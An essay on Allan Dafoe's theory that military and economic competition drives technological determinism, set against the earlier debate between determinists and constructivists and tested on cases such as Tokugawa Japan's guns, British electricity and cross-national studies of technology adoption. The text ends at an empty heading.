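# Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism: competition as the cause of technological determinism

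## The dispute over technological determinism before 2015

Technological determinism is a family of views about how far technology develops by its own logic and how far it shapes society. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) opens with the question underlying the long dispute over these views: who, if anyone, controls technological change? Dafoe, a social scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. He later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on frontier safety and governance. He answered that people do choose their technologies, but that military and economic competition puts groups that refuse powerful ones at a disadvantage until they adopt them or lose out.

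### The machine and its critics

The older determinists wrote mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s and treated technology as a single thing. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, used the term *la technique* for every method people use to get a result as efficiently as possible, including machines, bureaucracy, advertising, schooling and sport. Elwell (2026), in a chapter that shares the title of Ellul's 1980 book, *The Technological System*, describes the loop Ellul had in mind, in which a technique that works creates new problems and solving them takes more technique. Cars, for example, cause congestion and pollution, which require more engineering. Because techniques depend on one another, changing one disturbs many others, and people end up fitting their aims to the whole system. "Autonomy is the very condition of technological development," Ellul wrote. Elwell thinks Ellul plays down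 the organisations that want the innovations in the first place. The computer, for instance, grew out of the Allied armies' need for ballistic calculations, and the internet out of a US Department of Defense network.

Unlike Ellul, Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, distinguished two kinds of technology. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that the two had existed side by side, on and off, since late Neolithic times in the Near East. Democratic technics, which he thought as old as the first tools, meant small-scale production directed by the craftsman or farmer, and was weak but durable. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies that ran like machines. Mumford thought the authoritarian kind had returned in a far stronger form because automation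 had freed it from dependence on people who might disobey. He feared that it would wipe out democratic technics, but he called his essay a warning, not a prediction, and closed it with proposals that included redesigning cities for walkers.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was more careful still. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he took from Marx the idea that every generation inherits tools, and the social arrangements that go with them, that it did not choose. He asked whether it makes sense to say that "we" chose the design of supertankers, the form of Aristotle Onassis's shipping company and the eventual oil spill. People made each of the small decisions, but nobody decided on the combined result, and hardly anyone affected had a say. Winner doubted that "determinism" was the right word for this and suggested "technological drift".

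Later scholars looked for technology that developed autonomously and did not find it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) took a method that sociologists had developed for studying scientific knowledge and applied it to technology, using the bicycle as their case. They started from social groups and what each group saw in the object. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as a way to show off, while women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility", meaning that the groups disagreed about what the bicycle was for and therefore about what would improve it. The air tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not regard as a problem, and they accepted it only when it proved to be fast. Pinch and Bijker used the term "closure" for the point at which such arguments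 stop and one design comes to look obvious. On this account, the social groups rather than the mechanics settled the bicycle's design, and they might have settled on a different one.

This approach, social constructivism, explains technologies by the choices, interests and interpretations of social groups, and it came to dominate the field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, Dafoe summarised its case against the older writers as "You don't see the machine in the room." On this view, a close observer sees people with ideas and interests making decisions. Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in one of the leading departments for social constructivism, hoping to explain long-run patterns in history. He recalls hearing there that his project was technological determinism and therefore wrong, and that no serious scholar held that view.

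The dispute was partly moral, because a manager or minister who says that a technology is coming regardless can avoid responsibility for it. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes how talk of "agribusiness" in the mid-twentieth-century United States made the industrialisation of farming look like the next inevitable stage, so few people thought to contest the policies behind it. Dafoe responds to this kind of worry by arguing that reformers with a naive picture of what they can change will spend their effort where the system cancels it out.

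Dotson also thinks the constructivists criticized the wrong kind of determinism. He borrows a distinction from the political scientist Bruce Bimber. "Nomological" determinism holds that technology drives social change in a law-like way, whatever anyone wants. "Normative" determinism holds that technology develops on its own because societies have stopped judging it by anything except efficiency and profit, and have left the choices to engineers and markets. Dotson puts Ellul and Winner in the normative camp and wonders whether anyone outside the popular media holds the nomological view. The normative label seems plainly right for Winner but is harder to accept for Ellul, whose sentence about autonomy does not read like a complaint about neglect that better politics could fix.

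Dafoe tried to measure the hostility by searching Google Scholar for "technological determinism" within three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and reviewing the twenty highest-ranked references from each. Of these 60 references, 25 contained an explicit judgement of technological determinism, and 19 of those (76%) were critical. He took this as support for the remark that "technological determinism" is a critic's term, which scholars mostly apply to others. The sample is small, and more than half of the references contained no explicit judgement. The search also misses scholars who hold the view without using the phrase, such as a historian who believes that steam power remade Europe. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many scholars hold the view, though it is fair evidence of how the label was used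 in three journals where constructivists were strong.

### What counts as technology, and what counts as determinism

The dispute was partly due to the word "technology". Winner had already complained that it once meant the practical arts but had come to cover tools, organisations, methods and much else. Dafoe defined technologies by function, as artifacts, techniques, institutions and systems that do, or once did, some job. Under this definition, a drill manual is a technology, as is a rifle. He used the term "sociotechnical system" for a working arrangement of technologies and people, such as an army or a power grid.

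The definition matches how armies and power grids work, since neither does much without its people and rules. But if institutions are technologies, then much of "society" counts as both cause and effect in the claim that technology shapes society, which makes the claim harder to refute.

Dafoe sorted the claims that critics had lumped together. The easiest to accept is technological politics, the idea that people pursue political ends by building them into things. The standard example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another, which Dafoe describes as an allegation, is that the New York planner Robert Moses tried to keep Black residents without cars away from the beach by having bridges built too low for buses. In these examples, the structures serve their planners' aims, even long after the planners are gone, so the technology is not autonomous.

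Technological momentum is the inertia a system gains as people invest money in it and build skills and habits around it. For example, Americans built spread-out cities around the car, and it is now hard to add dense, walkable centres to them. Dafoe accepts the idea but suspects that scholars exaggerate its effects. When they say that electric cars or wind power would have won with a bit more early investment, he tends to think that the path taken was more viable.

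The best example of unintended consequences is one that Winner took from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland deliberately began herding reindeer with snowmobiles, but they did not intend the changes that followed. A schoolteacher had brought in the first snowmobile for fishing trips. Herders could now do the annual roundup all at once, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer used to people, and the animals became half wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put a strain on pregnant females. Machines and fuel cost cash, and many families sold their animals and stopped herding. A very equal society quickly became unequal.

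Some technological trends seem to have an internal logic. Dafoe's example is Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which people could forecast years ahead. It is also hard to imagine some technologies arriving in a different order, such as nuclear power before coal. Moore's Law is perhaps a weaker example than it looks, because chip makers published roadmaps based on the curve and invested to keep up with it, so some of the regularity came from people expecting it.

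The last two items in the typology concern the people who adopt technologies. Winner wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" characterises modern technological politics, and compared it to the American founders sleeping through the constitutional convention of 1787. In his account, new systems set the terms of common life without debate. Mumford's citizens, by contrast, know what they are accepting. They get food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly have had before, provided that they take everything the system supplies and ask for nothing else. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe". The idea explains well why people stop resisting, but because people can refuse a bribe, it is a weak explanation of why they could not have resisted.

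Dafoe treated "hard" and "soft" determinism as parts of one continuum. Towards the hard end, technology follows its own course and people can decide very little. Towards the soft end, they can decide a good deal, within limits set by earlier technology. Technological politics is soft enough that many constructivists would accept it, while a trend with a real internal logic belongs near the hard end. Momentum moves from soft towards hard as a system ages. For example, a city can choose its street plan fairly freely at first, but changing it later is very expensive. Sleepwalking and bribery look like hard determinism but are soft, because people could act differently if they paid attention or refused the goods. Arguments against hard determinism therefore don't refute most of the views that were called technological determinism.

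### Large scale, small scale

One pattern in the literature shaped Dafoe's position more than any other. In a 1988 article, the historian of technology Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing on technology and found no consensus on determinism, though views varied by discipline. Philosophers of technology were the keenest determinists. Business historians credited technology with producing the modern corporation. Labour historians, who studied how workers blunted or rejected the machines their managers brought in, were the most opposed to determinism. Misa mainly argued that the scale of a study explained more than its discipline did. Scholars who took a large-scale view treated "the Machine" as a cause of history, while in small-scale studies that causal role was absent and could not appear. Two decades later, in *Findings follow framings*, Misa still regarded it as an unsolved problem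 of method that research at different scales yields contradictory results, and he thought scholars needed ways of moving between the scales.

Dafoe rejects as unfair the suggestion by some constructivists that large-scale historians see an autonomous machine because they study history at too large a scale to see the people. In his view, large patterns are real and need explaining, and the tools of ethnography cannot explain them. Germany and Japan, devastated in the Second World War, returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within about a decade. Archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. These patterns cannot all be explained by people getting what they wanted, because some of the trends were bad for those who lived through them. Farming spread even though the typical person was probably less healthy for thousands of years after its adoption.

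Misa's pattern does not show which of these readings is correct. It describes scholars, and it would look the same if large-scale history produced an illusion, if close study produced one, or if determinists just preferred to write long histories. Dafoe therefore needed a separate argument that both sides could be right, and he used the example of a traffic jam. The cars in a jam move forwards, but the jam itself moves backwards along the road as cars leave at the front and others brake at the rear. An observer in a passenger seat and an observer in a helicopter would report opposite directions of travel, and both would be correct.

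The example shows that a whole can behave in a way that none of its parts does, so case studies of people making decisions, however many there are, do not refute a claim about the long run. The bicycle might have looked different, but transport would probably still have become faster. This reconciles determinists and historians only when their claims are about different scales. If a determinist says that a country was bound to adopt a certain technology by a certain date, and a historian finds that the country could have decided otherwise, they disagree about the same decision and one of them is wrong.

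A traffic jam moves backwards because drivers brake when the car in front brakes, and they react a little late, so the delay passes down the line. Anyone can derive this pattern from the drivers' habits and see what would break it up, such as drivers keeping longer gaps. The determinists Ellul and Mumford described the direction of technological change but offered no comparable explanation for it. They wrote as though technology itself were in control, which is what the constructivists objected to.

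Dafoe later found a fairer comparison for their position. In it, some scientists explain waves by wind and others by thrown stones. A colleague reports that water everywhere is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot say how the Moon would pull on it. The others shouldn't dismiss the observation, though they can reasonably ask for the cause. Dafoe thought determinism before 2015 was in much the same state. It had patterns but lacked a microfoundation, an account of how the actions of individuals and groups produce those patterns. He proposed to fill this gap with competition between groups.

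## How competition selects technologies: the 2015 theory

The American historian Lynn White Jr wrote in 1962 that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to enter, which became a famous argument against determinism. Dafoe agreed that a device only opens the door, but argued that military and economic competition forces people through it, because a group can safely ignore a new technology only while its rivals do the same. He later repeated this argument to 80,000 Hours.

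In a 2015 article, Dafoe turned this retort into a theory, military-economic adaptationism, with three conditions. Groups must compete intensely and for a long time. Technology must make new sociotechnical arrangements possible, such as an army with firearms and the drill to use them. Some of these arrangements must give the groups that adopt them a military or economic advantage.

Three things follow when these conditions hold. The simplest is that groups with the advantageous arrangement proliferate. This is nearly true by definition, because an advantage in war or trade brings the land, money and people a group needs to maintain and extend its way of living.

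Over many rounds of competition, sociotechnical systems also become adapted to it. "Adapted" means only that a system is good at winning. An adapted system may make its members sicker or less free, as early farming probably did. A system can also become adapted without anyone understanding why it works. Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), a book on how selection produces well-fitted things, gives the example of rice farmers in Bali, who flood, plant and drain their terraces by the calendar of a rice goddess. Following the calendar distributes the water and keeps yields high, though the farmers who developed the system knew nothing about nitrogen.

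The last implication limits the other two. Competition produces a long-run trend only if it keeps rewarding the same trait. If cavalry beats infantry in one century and loses to it in the next, armies will change each time but in no overall direction. Speed has nearly always helped armies and traders, so the theory can explain why transport kept getting faster, but it gives no reason to expect a trend in the shape of temples.

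The first city-state civilisations seem to fit this. Cziko lists features shared by those in Africa, China, the Middle East, India and the Americas, including a supreme ruler, a religion that supported the ruler's authority, and preaching about duty and self-sacrifice in war. Their gods and rituals, however, differed greatly. We would expect this pattern if competition favoured obedience and cooperation but it mattered little which god people obeyed. This is weak evidence, though, because rulers everywhere might want obedient subjects even without dangerous neighbours.

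### The stirrup

Advantage is the hardest of the three conditions to establish, and White's own work shows why. The book with the remark about the door also contains one of the best-known determinist arguments in medieval history. As Hemming recounts in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White claimed that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw in the 730s what stirrups could do for a rider with a lance. In White's account, Martel then built up his cavalry and granted land to warriors so that they could keep warhorses, and this began feudalism.

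Peter Sawyer, an early reviewer, accused White of "technical determinism", and in 1970 two other historians, Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach, rebutted most of his evidence. Later, Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle and Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse, showing that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but fought the Normans at Hastings without them and lost. However, the Bayeux Tapestry seems to show Norman horsemen often throwing their lances or stabbing overhand, which made little use of the firmer seat that stirrups provide.

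The slow spread of the stirrup does not contradict Dafoe's theory. If stirrups added little to a good saddle, competition put little pressure on anyone to adopt them. But this defence works only because Connolly and Hyland tested the advantage separately. Inferring the advantage from the stirrup's eventual spread would be circular.

### Conquest, absorption and imitation

An advantageous arrangement can spread in several ways. A group with it may conquer its neighbours and impose it on them. The group may also absorb them more peacefully, as when people leave a poor region for a rich one or a large firm buys a small one. Other groups may copy the arrangement to avoid being conquered or absorbed.

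All three count as selection in Dafoe's theory, because what survives or disappears is a way of organising people and machines. A kingdom that copies its enemy's army may keep its king and its language, but it loses its old way of fighting. The theory can therefore hold even if few societies die out, and a society's survival is poor evidence that it was free to choose.

The theory's microfoundation is supposed to explain the behaviour of individuals, so treating groups as the competitors leaves a gap. A soldier may die in a battle that benefits the rest of his group, so it isn't obvious why soldiers fight. Cziko discusses several explanations from biology and game theory. People help relatives, and they help strangers who are likely to help them later, provided they can tell who belongs to the group. Visible marks make members easier to recognise. Luo men in Kenya had two front teeth knocked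 out, while the neighbouring Kipsigis stretched a hole in the ear until it was two inches wide.

Dafoe's theory mostly assumes that groups hold together. A group that cannot get its members to cooperate will gain little from a powerful weapon, which is a good reason to count institutions as technologies, as he does.

### How a small advantage adds up

A made-up example, not Dafoe's, shows how fast an advantage can spread a technology. If 1% of a population belongs to groups that have adopted it, and these groups grow 5% faster in each period than the rest, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.05 each period. After *t* periods it is 1.05^*t*/99. Adopters make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99/ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. If adopters grow 20% faster, it takes about 25 periods.

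With the 5% advantage, adopters are still only about 10% of the population after 50 periods, but they reach half after another 44. An observer at period 50 might reasonably conclude that most people had considered the technology and rejected it.

How long adopters take to reach half the total also depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, they get there within a long human lifetime. If it is a generation of 25 years, it takes more than 2,300 years, and few rivalries last that long. This is why Dafoe requires competition to be prolonged as well as intense.

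Imitation speeds up adoption. If 1% of the remaining non-adopters also switch in each period, adopters with a 5% growth advantage reach a 50% share after about 32 periods instead of 94.

If there is again no imitation, and a rule cancels the advantage, perhaps through a tax that leaves adopters growing no faster than anyone else, their share stops growing. A rule introduced after 50 periods would hold that share at about 10% without reducing it, and growth would resume from there if the rule lapsed. A rule that only reduces the advantage slows the spread but doesn't stop it. With an advantage of 1% from the start, adopters would still reach half after about 462 periods.

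The example assumes that the advantage stays the same however many groups adopt the technology, but real advantages often change. The first merchant with a faster ship probably gains more than the fiftieth. If the advantage becomes a handicap, the adopters' share falls.

### Other kinds of selection

This arithmetic does not depend on war or trade. Adopters would spread in the same way if people preferred their products. Dafoe therefore presented military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies and institutions vary and spread at different rates, whatever the cause of selection.

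Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, treat variation and selection as a general way to explain why one thing fits another, with biological evolution as only one instance. They argue that it therefore doesn't matter that machines have no genes, which is a common reason for worrying that selection theories of technology are only a loose analogy with biology. In one of their examples, passing tyres knock gravel about in all directions, but a stone that lands at the edge of the road stays there because no tyre reaches it. The gravel collects at the edges even though no stone had any tendency to move that way.

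They also claim that a process that regularly meets some requirement without selection does so by luck or because something guided it. Luck is a poor explanation for regular success, and the guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. A constructivist could accept this and still think it misses the point. If a minister's foresight guided the choice of a weapon, the interesting facts may be about that minister, even if selection explains why humans have foresight.

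Earlier writers had described technology in selectionist terms, but they disagreed about what varies. Cziko compares two such accounts, neither of which depends on armies. George Basalla started from artifacts, and pointed out that Americans patented more than 1,000 smokestack designs in the nineteenth century, meant to catch sparks from wood-burning locomotives. In his account, people then choose which artifacts a workshop or factory will copy. Joel Mokyr started from techniques, meaning the knowledge of how to make something, and thought that they compete mainly on cost for a given quality.

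Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle can be retold in the same way, with builders producing a variety of designs and social groups selecting among them. Dafoe could therefore treat mild constructivism as another special case of selectionism, in which culture does most of the selecting.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe arranged the kinds of selection in levels, with psychology and local circumstances at the bottom, then culture, then military and economic competition. His doctoral thesis put the natural environment at the top. The lower levels select among the ways of living that the higher levels allow to last. For example, someone who wants to make a new kind of art can just start, but to spread it everywhere they will need money, and other groups must not oppose it too strongly. Over centuries, the society that supports the art must also survive competition with its neighbours.

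Stronger constructivists, who think that social groups settle even what it means for a machine to work, would not accept a theory in which some machines win because they work better, whatever people think of them. Dafoe would have to reply that a group can't undo a military defeat by reinterpreting it. This is convincing for weapons such as cannon but much less so for civilian machines such as bicycles.

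The general theory is so broad that it is difficult to disagree with, which is a weakness. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human society at some level of abstraction, but he denies that social scientists must therefore make large changes to their practices. Supporters of Darwinian social science often conflate these two claims. Similarly, a constructivist can accept Dafoe's general theory, agree to be called a selectionist, and carry on exactly as before. Only the narrower theory, which specifies what does the selecting, contains a claim that constructivists could dispute.

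The selective environment is not always easy to specify. Desmond points out in *The Generalized Selective Environment* that an animal and its environment are fairly separable, whereas people are deeply entangled with the moral, social and institutional environments that are supposed to select among them. For example, a company that advertises to its customers and lobbies for the laws that govern its market partly creates the conditions that select it. This objection weakens the general theory more than its military version, because a country usually can't persuade an invading army to judge it by another standard. But even foreign armies are not wholly external, since each country builds its army partly in response to the others.

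### Anticipating competition

Wars are common over centuries but rare in daily life, which may be one reason why the small-scale studies that Misa reviewed did not find "the Machine". Most groups that adopt a powerful technology do so before anyone has defeated them. Dafoe explained this by vicarious selection, in which people anticipate what will succeed in competition and adapt before they are forced to. He took the idea from Walter Vincenti, a historian of technology who had used it to explain how engineers learned to design aircraft.

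Vincenti distinguished direct trials, in which people build a device and use it, from vicarious ones. As Cziko retells it, French builders made direct trials between 1901 and 1908, building and trying to fly one full-sized aircraft after another, and usually crashing. They were not looking systematically for the principles of flight, so they learned little from each crash about what to build next.

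The Wright brothers tested scale models in a wind tunnel and could reject several designs in the time a French team needed to build one aircraft. They had also studied George Cayley's work on fixed-wing flight from the early 1800s, which let them divide the problem into lift, thrust and control and deal with each separately. Vincenti also counted calculations on paper as vicarious trials, since they let an engineer discard a bad design without building even a model.

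In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls that from 1946 to 1948 he ran one of the first two American supersonic wind tunnels large enough for aerodynamic testing, where he studied a family of 19 related wings. The idea of vicarious selection came largely from Campbell.

General staffs play out wars on maps, and firms work out what will happen if a competitor automates first. Both reject the losing options in advance, so competition can shape a society even during long periods of peace. Anticipation also speeds up adoption, because a government that fears a war can copy its neighbour's artillery within a few years.

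However, vicarious selection makes the theory harder to test, which Dafoe acknowledges as a methodological challenge. If ministers buy warships because they expect a war, the records will show what the ministers believed. A historian could then attribute the purchase to an ideology of military greatness, or a firm's decisions to an ideology of capitalism. The two explanations predict different outcomes when the belief is wrong. Under vicarious selection, leaders who prepare for the wrong kind of war should lose or change their minds, whereas an ideology might continue regardless.

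Anticipation is also only as good as the model it relies on. A wind tunnel is useful because the air in it behaves enough like the air around a real aircraft. *The Organization of Knowledge*, a critique of Campbell that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that he never satisfactorily explained what makes one thing a stand-in for another. States face this problem in practice because they can't check a war game against the next war until it happens. Vicarious selection could lead several countries to make the same mistake if they all studied the same past war.

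### Where competition binds

Dafoe does not think competition is the only cause of technological determinism. He told 80,000 Hours that the main ideas behind training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone was likely to make the breakthrough fairly soon. The price of computing largely determined the timing, and no war or even a serious rival was needed. An example of technological determinism is therefore not necessarily an example of military-economic adaptationism, and evidence against Dafoe's theory is not necessarily evidence against determinism in general.

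Competition also constrains some groups much more than others. Dafoe thought that military competition constrains groups most when they share no norms, because nothing then limits what they may do to each other. Competition constrains groups least in regulated markets, where a government can ban a dangerous but profitable process for every firm at once, so a firm that would have refused to use it anyway loses nothing by refusing. Such a ban is the rule that cancels the advantage in the worked example. But it covers only firms within the government's reach, so a country that bans the process may still lose business to one that allows it.

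Military competition is also weaker today than it was for most of history. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, asked whether fear of invasion really determines housing policy in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot and that the world had much more of a common culture than 100 or 300 years ago. But he thought the pressure remained, because the claim that a country is falling behind an adversary can still motivate domestic reform.

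That pressure is weaker than the kind the theory started with. A politician can use national security to win support for a reform that has little to do with defence, and a country that ignores the argument may suffer no harm. For rich countries at peace, the theory probably has to rely mostly on economic competition.

The natural environment also limits societies, since one that wins all its wars can still ruin its land. But Dafoe thought relative performance matters more in war and markets than in ecological survival. To survive in its environment, a society mostly has to do well enough, and the pressure eases once it does. In war it has to do better than its enemies, who are also trying to improve. A harvest that fed a village in 1800 would have fed as many people in 1900, but an army equipped to win in 1800 would have had little chance against one from 1900.

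## Japan, British electricity and other tests of the theory

Dafoe tested his theory on Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. He wanted a society that had gone against what military and economic competition rewarded, to see how long it lasted and what ended it.

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, when regional lords had been fighting one another for decades. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and lords who could arm large numbers of foot soldiers gained an advantage. Three warlords in succession used such armies to unify the country. The last of them, Tokugawa Ieyasu, destroyed his remaining rivals at Osaka in 1615, and Japan then had hardly any war for more than two centuries.

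The Tokugawa had no serious enemy, so they could put social order ahead of firepower. Guns were a problem for a regime led by swordsmen, because a peasant could learn to shoot fairly quickly. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan "lost the technology". In the 1630s the regime also banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki.

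In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind, and their guns outclassed anything on shore. He came back the next year with a larger fleet and got a treaty. The upheaval that followed ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government took power in the emperor's name. It sent people to the West to study industry, introduced conscription and built a modern navy, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

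The claim that Japan lost the technology closely follows *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and historians of Japan have disputed that claim. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that villagers kept large numbers of guns to drive boar and deer off their crops. The regional lords also kept arsenals and gunnery schools. The shogunate restricted who could own guns and for what purposes, but the Japanese never lost the ability to make them.

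According to the historians, Japan stopped improving its guns. Many of its soldiers still had matchlocks in the 1850s, long after European armies had replaced theirs. Much of this looks like neglect, so it is weaker evidence of a society refusing a powerful weapon. It still fits Dafoe's condition that competition must be intense, because Japanese gunnery developed quickly while the lords were at war and stagnated once the wars ended. The ban on foreign travel is a better example of a deliberate choice that the regime could sustain only while stronger powers left it alone.

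The years after Perry's visit also help distinguish the effects of military pressure from those of admiration for the West. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, wanted to expel the foreigners, and both fared badly against Western warships in 1863–64. Their leaders had no wish to imitate Europeans at first, but after these defeats they bought Western weapons and used them to overthrow the shogunate.

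Wiblin suggested in the interview that Japan had this freedom only because it was an island, and that a society on the steppes of Asia would have feared invasion too much to fall so far behind. Isolation therefore gave Japan about two centuries of choice, but Dafoe says this lasted only as long as the West chose not to force Japan to change. Japan is only one case, though, and Dafoe picked it partly because anticipation obscures the cause less there than in most countries.

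### British electricity

Dafoe's other case comes from *Networks of Power* (1983) by Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology. Before the First World War, Britain had hundreds of small electricity suppliers, many of them run by town councils. Greater London had about 70 generating stations and ten frequencies, which made it hard for neighbouring systems to share power. Hughes thought this arrangement suited the British attachment to local self-government. Berlin and Chicago had larger, unified systems that used their equipment more efficiently.

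Dafoe's 2015 article dates the pressure for change to the First World War, but in the interview he said that the local systems lasted until the Second. The earlier date is right. Munitions factories needed more electricity than many small stations could supply, so wartime officials pressed neighbouring systems to connect. Parliament appointed national Electricity Commissioners in 1919 but gave them little authority to compel anyone. In 1926 it created the Central Electricity Board, which had built most of the national grid by 1933.

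The war exposed the drawbacks of small systems, but Parliament voted for the grid eight years after the armistice, when industrial costs were a bigger worry than invasion. The case therefore supports the economic half of the theory at least as well as the military half. Britain gave up local control of the main transmission lines and much generation, but councils and local companies continued to distribute and sell electricity until nationalisation in 1948.

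### Do states adopt technology faster under pressure?

Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but Milner and Solstad (2021) looked for one across nearly 160 countries in *Technological Change and the International System*. Established industries usually resist new technology and lobby governments to block it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments override this resistance more often when they fear other states.

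In their formal model, a government chooses how much to support a technology, *s*, and more support makes the country stronger. With probability *p*, the country gets into a dispute with another country, of strength λ. If the gap |*s* − λ| is below a certain threshold, both sides escalate and either may win. If the gap is above it, the weaker side backs down. Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the system as τ = *p*/γ, where γ is how widely strength varies between states. When γ is small, an opponent is more likely to be a near-equal, so a little extra strength is more likely to matter. As τ rises, the government's best choice of *s* rises.

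To measure how unevenly power was spread, Milner and Solstad averaged each state's shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. If π is a state's average share and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is √[(Σπ² − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*)]. This is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. They compared it with how fast the use per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, grew each year between 1820 and 2008. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average (0.24 instead of 0.28), use grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%.

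The main test has about 82,500 observations, one for each country, technology and year, but this number overstates the evidence. Concentration has only one worldwide value each year, so the test in effect compares fewer than 200 years, and neighbouring years are similar. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 yearly world averages. The relationship held, and concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption.

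They then used Granger tests to check which change came first. In these tests, one series helps to predict another if adding its past values improves on predictions made from the second series' own past alone. Past concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. They acknowledge that this order in time cannot by itself establish a cause. Industrialisation, for instance, could have changed the balance of power first and the use of technology a few years later. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technology and world politics affect each other, which would make the two hard to separate over the long run.

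Two further results fit Dafoe's theory fairly well. Milner and Solstad guessed that televisions and cash machines help a country less in a confrontation than trucks or power stations do. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, the relationship became about 20% stronger. They also found no clear relationship between adoption and having been at war the year before, which is what we would expect if governments respond mostly to the threat of conflict, as vicarious selection implies.

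The Swedish case is better evidence of how the pressure works. For more than 25 years, members of the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways, and attempts to raise private money had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament met in late November and soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

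Swedish politicians' fear of war had changed, but they had known for years that trains could move troops, so a discovery about railways does not explain the decision. Some supporters may have wanted railways anyway and found defence a convenient argument, but that argument worked in 1853 after others had failed for decades.

### Warfare and the growth of large states

Most of the countries in Milner and Solstad's data were in no danger of disappearing, so their results mainly concern imitation and anticipation. Conquest matters more in the work of Peter Turchin, a leading figure in cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated Africa and Eurasia on a grid of squares 100 kilometres across.

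Each farming square starts as an independent society. The squares next to the Eurasian steppe start with military technologies, which represent chariots and cavalry and gradually spread outwards. Societies can also gain "ultrasocial" traits, meaning institutions such as a professional bureaucracy that help very large groups cooperate. These traits take resources to maintain, so societies lose them much more easily than they gain them. Larger societies with more of these traits tend to win wars, and the squares they conquer may adopt their institutions. Better military technology makes adoption more likely, and mountains make it less likely.

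Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The comparison covered 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras, or 7,941 data points. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where large states were common. Without the spread of military technology, it explained only 16%.

This shows that warfare could have produced the pattern, but not that it did, because the modellers built selection by war into the simulation. Living near the steppe might also have mattered for other reasons, such as trade. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, a follow-up by Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), used statistics instead of a simulation and found that both factors predict where large societies formed. This is stronger evidence that distance from the steppe mattered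 than that warfare was the reason.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, compared warfare with other explanations of social complexity. They used records on 373 societies in 35 regions from Seshat, a database of past societies. They tested which of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in punishing gods, predicted a society's size and organisation a century later. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor. Farming also mattered, while trade, public works and class conflict added little consistent predictive power.

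A lag of a century makes it less likely that large states caused the military technology. The history of cavalry also makes this less likely, because stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare and large states adopted it later. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) had already found that world population, links between regions, iron and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while the features of individual states played no major role.

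However, "cause" in the 2022 study means prediction over time, and a factor the researchers left out could still drive both the predictor and the outcome. They also used the variety and sophistication of weapons and armour as a proxy for the intensity of warfare. They report that it correlates closely with a more direct measure, but it could mislead in cases like Tokugawa Japan, which had full arsenals and almost no war. The proxy may also partly reflect advances outside warfare, since iron made better ploughs as well as better swords. The studies also provide few independent tests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

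### "Just so" stories and rival motives

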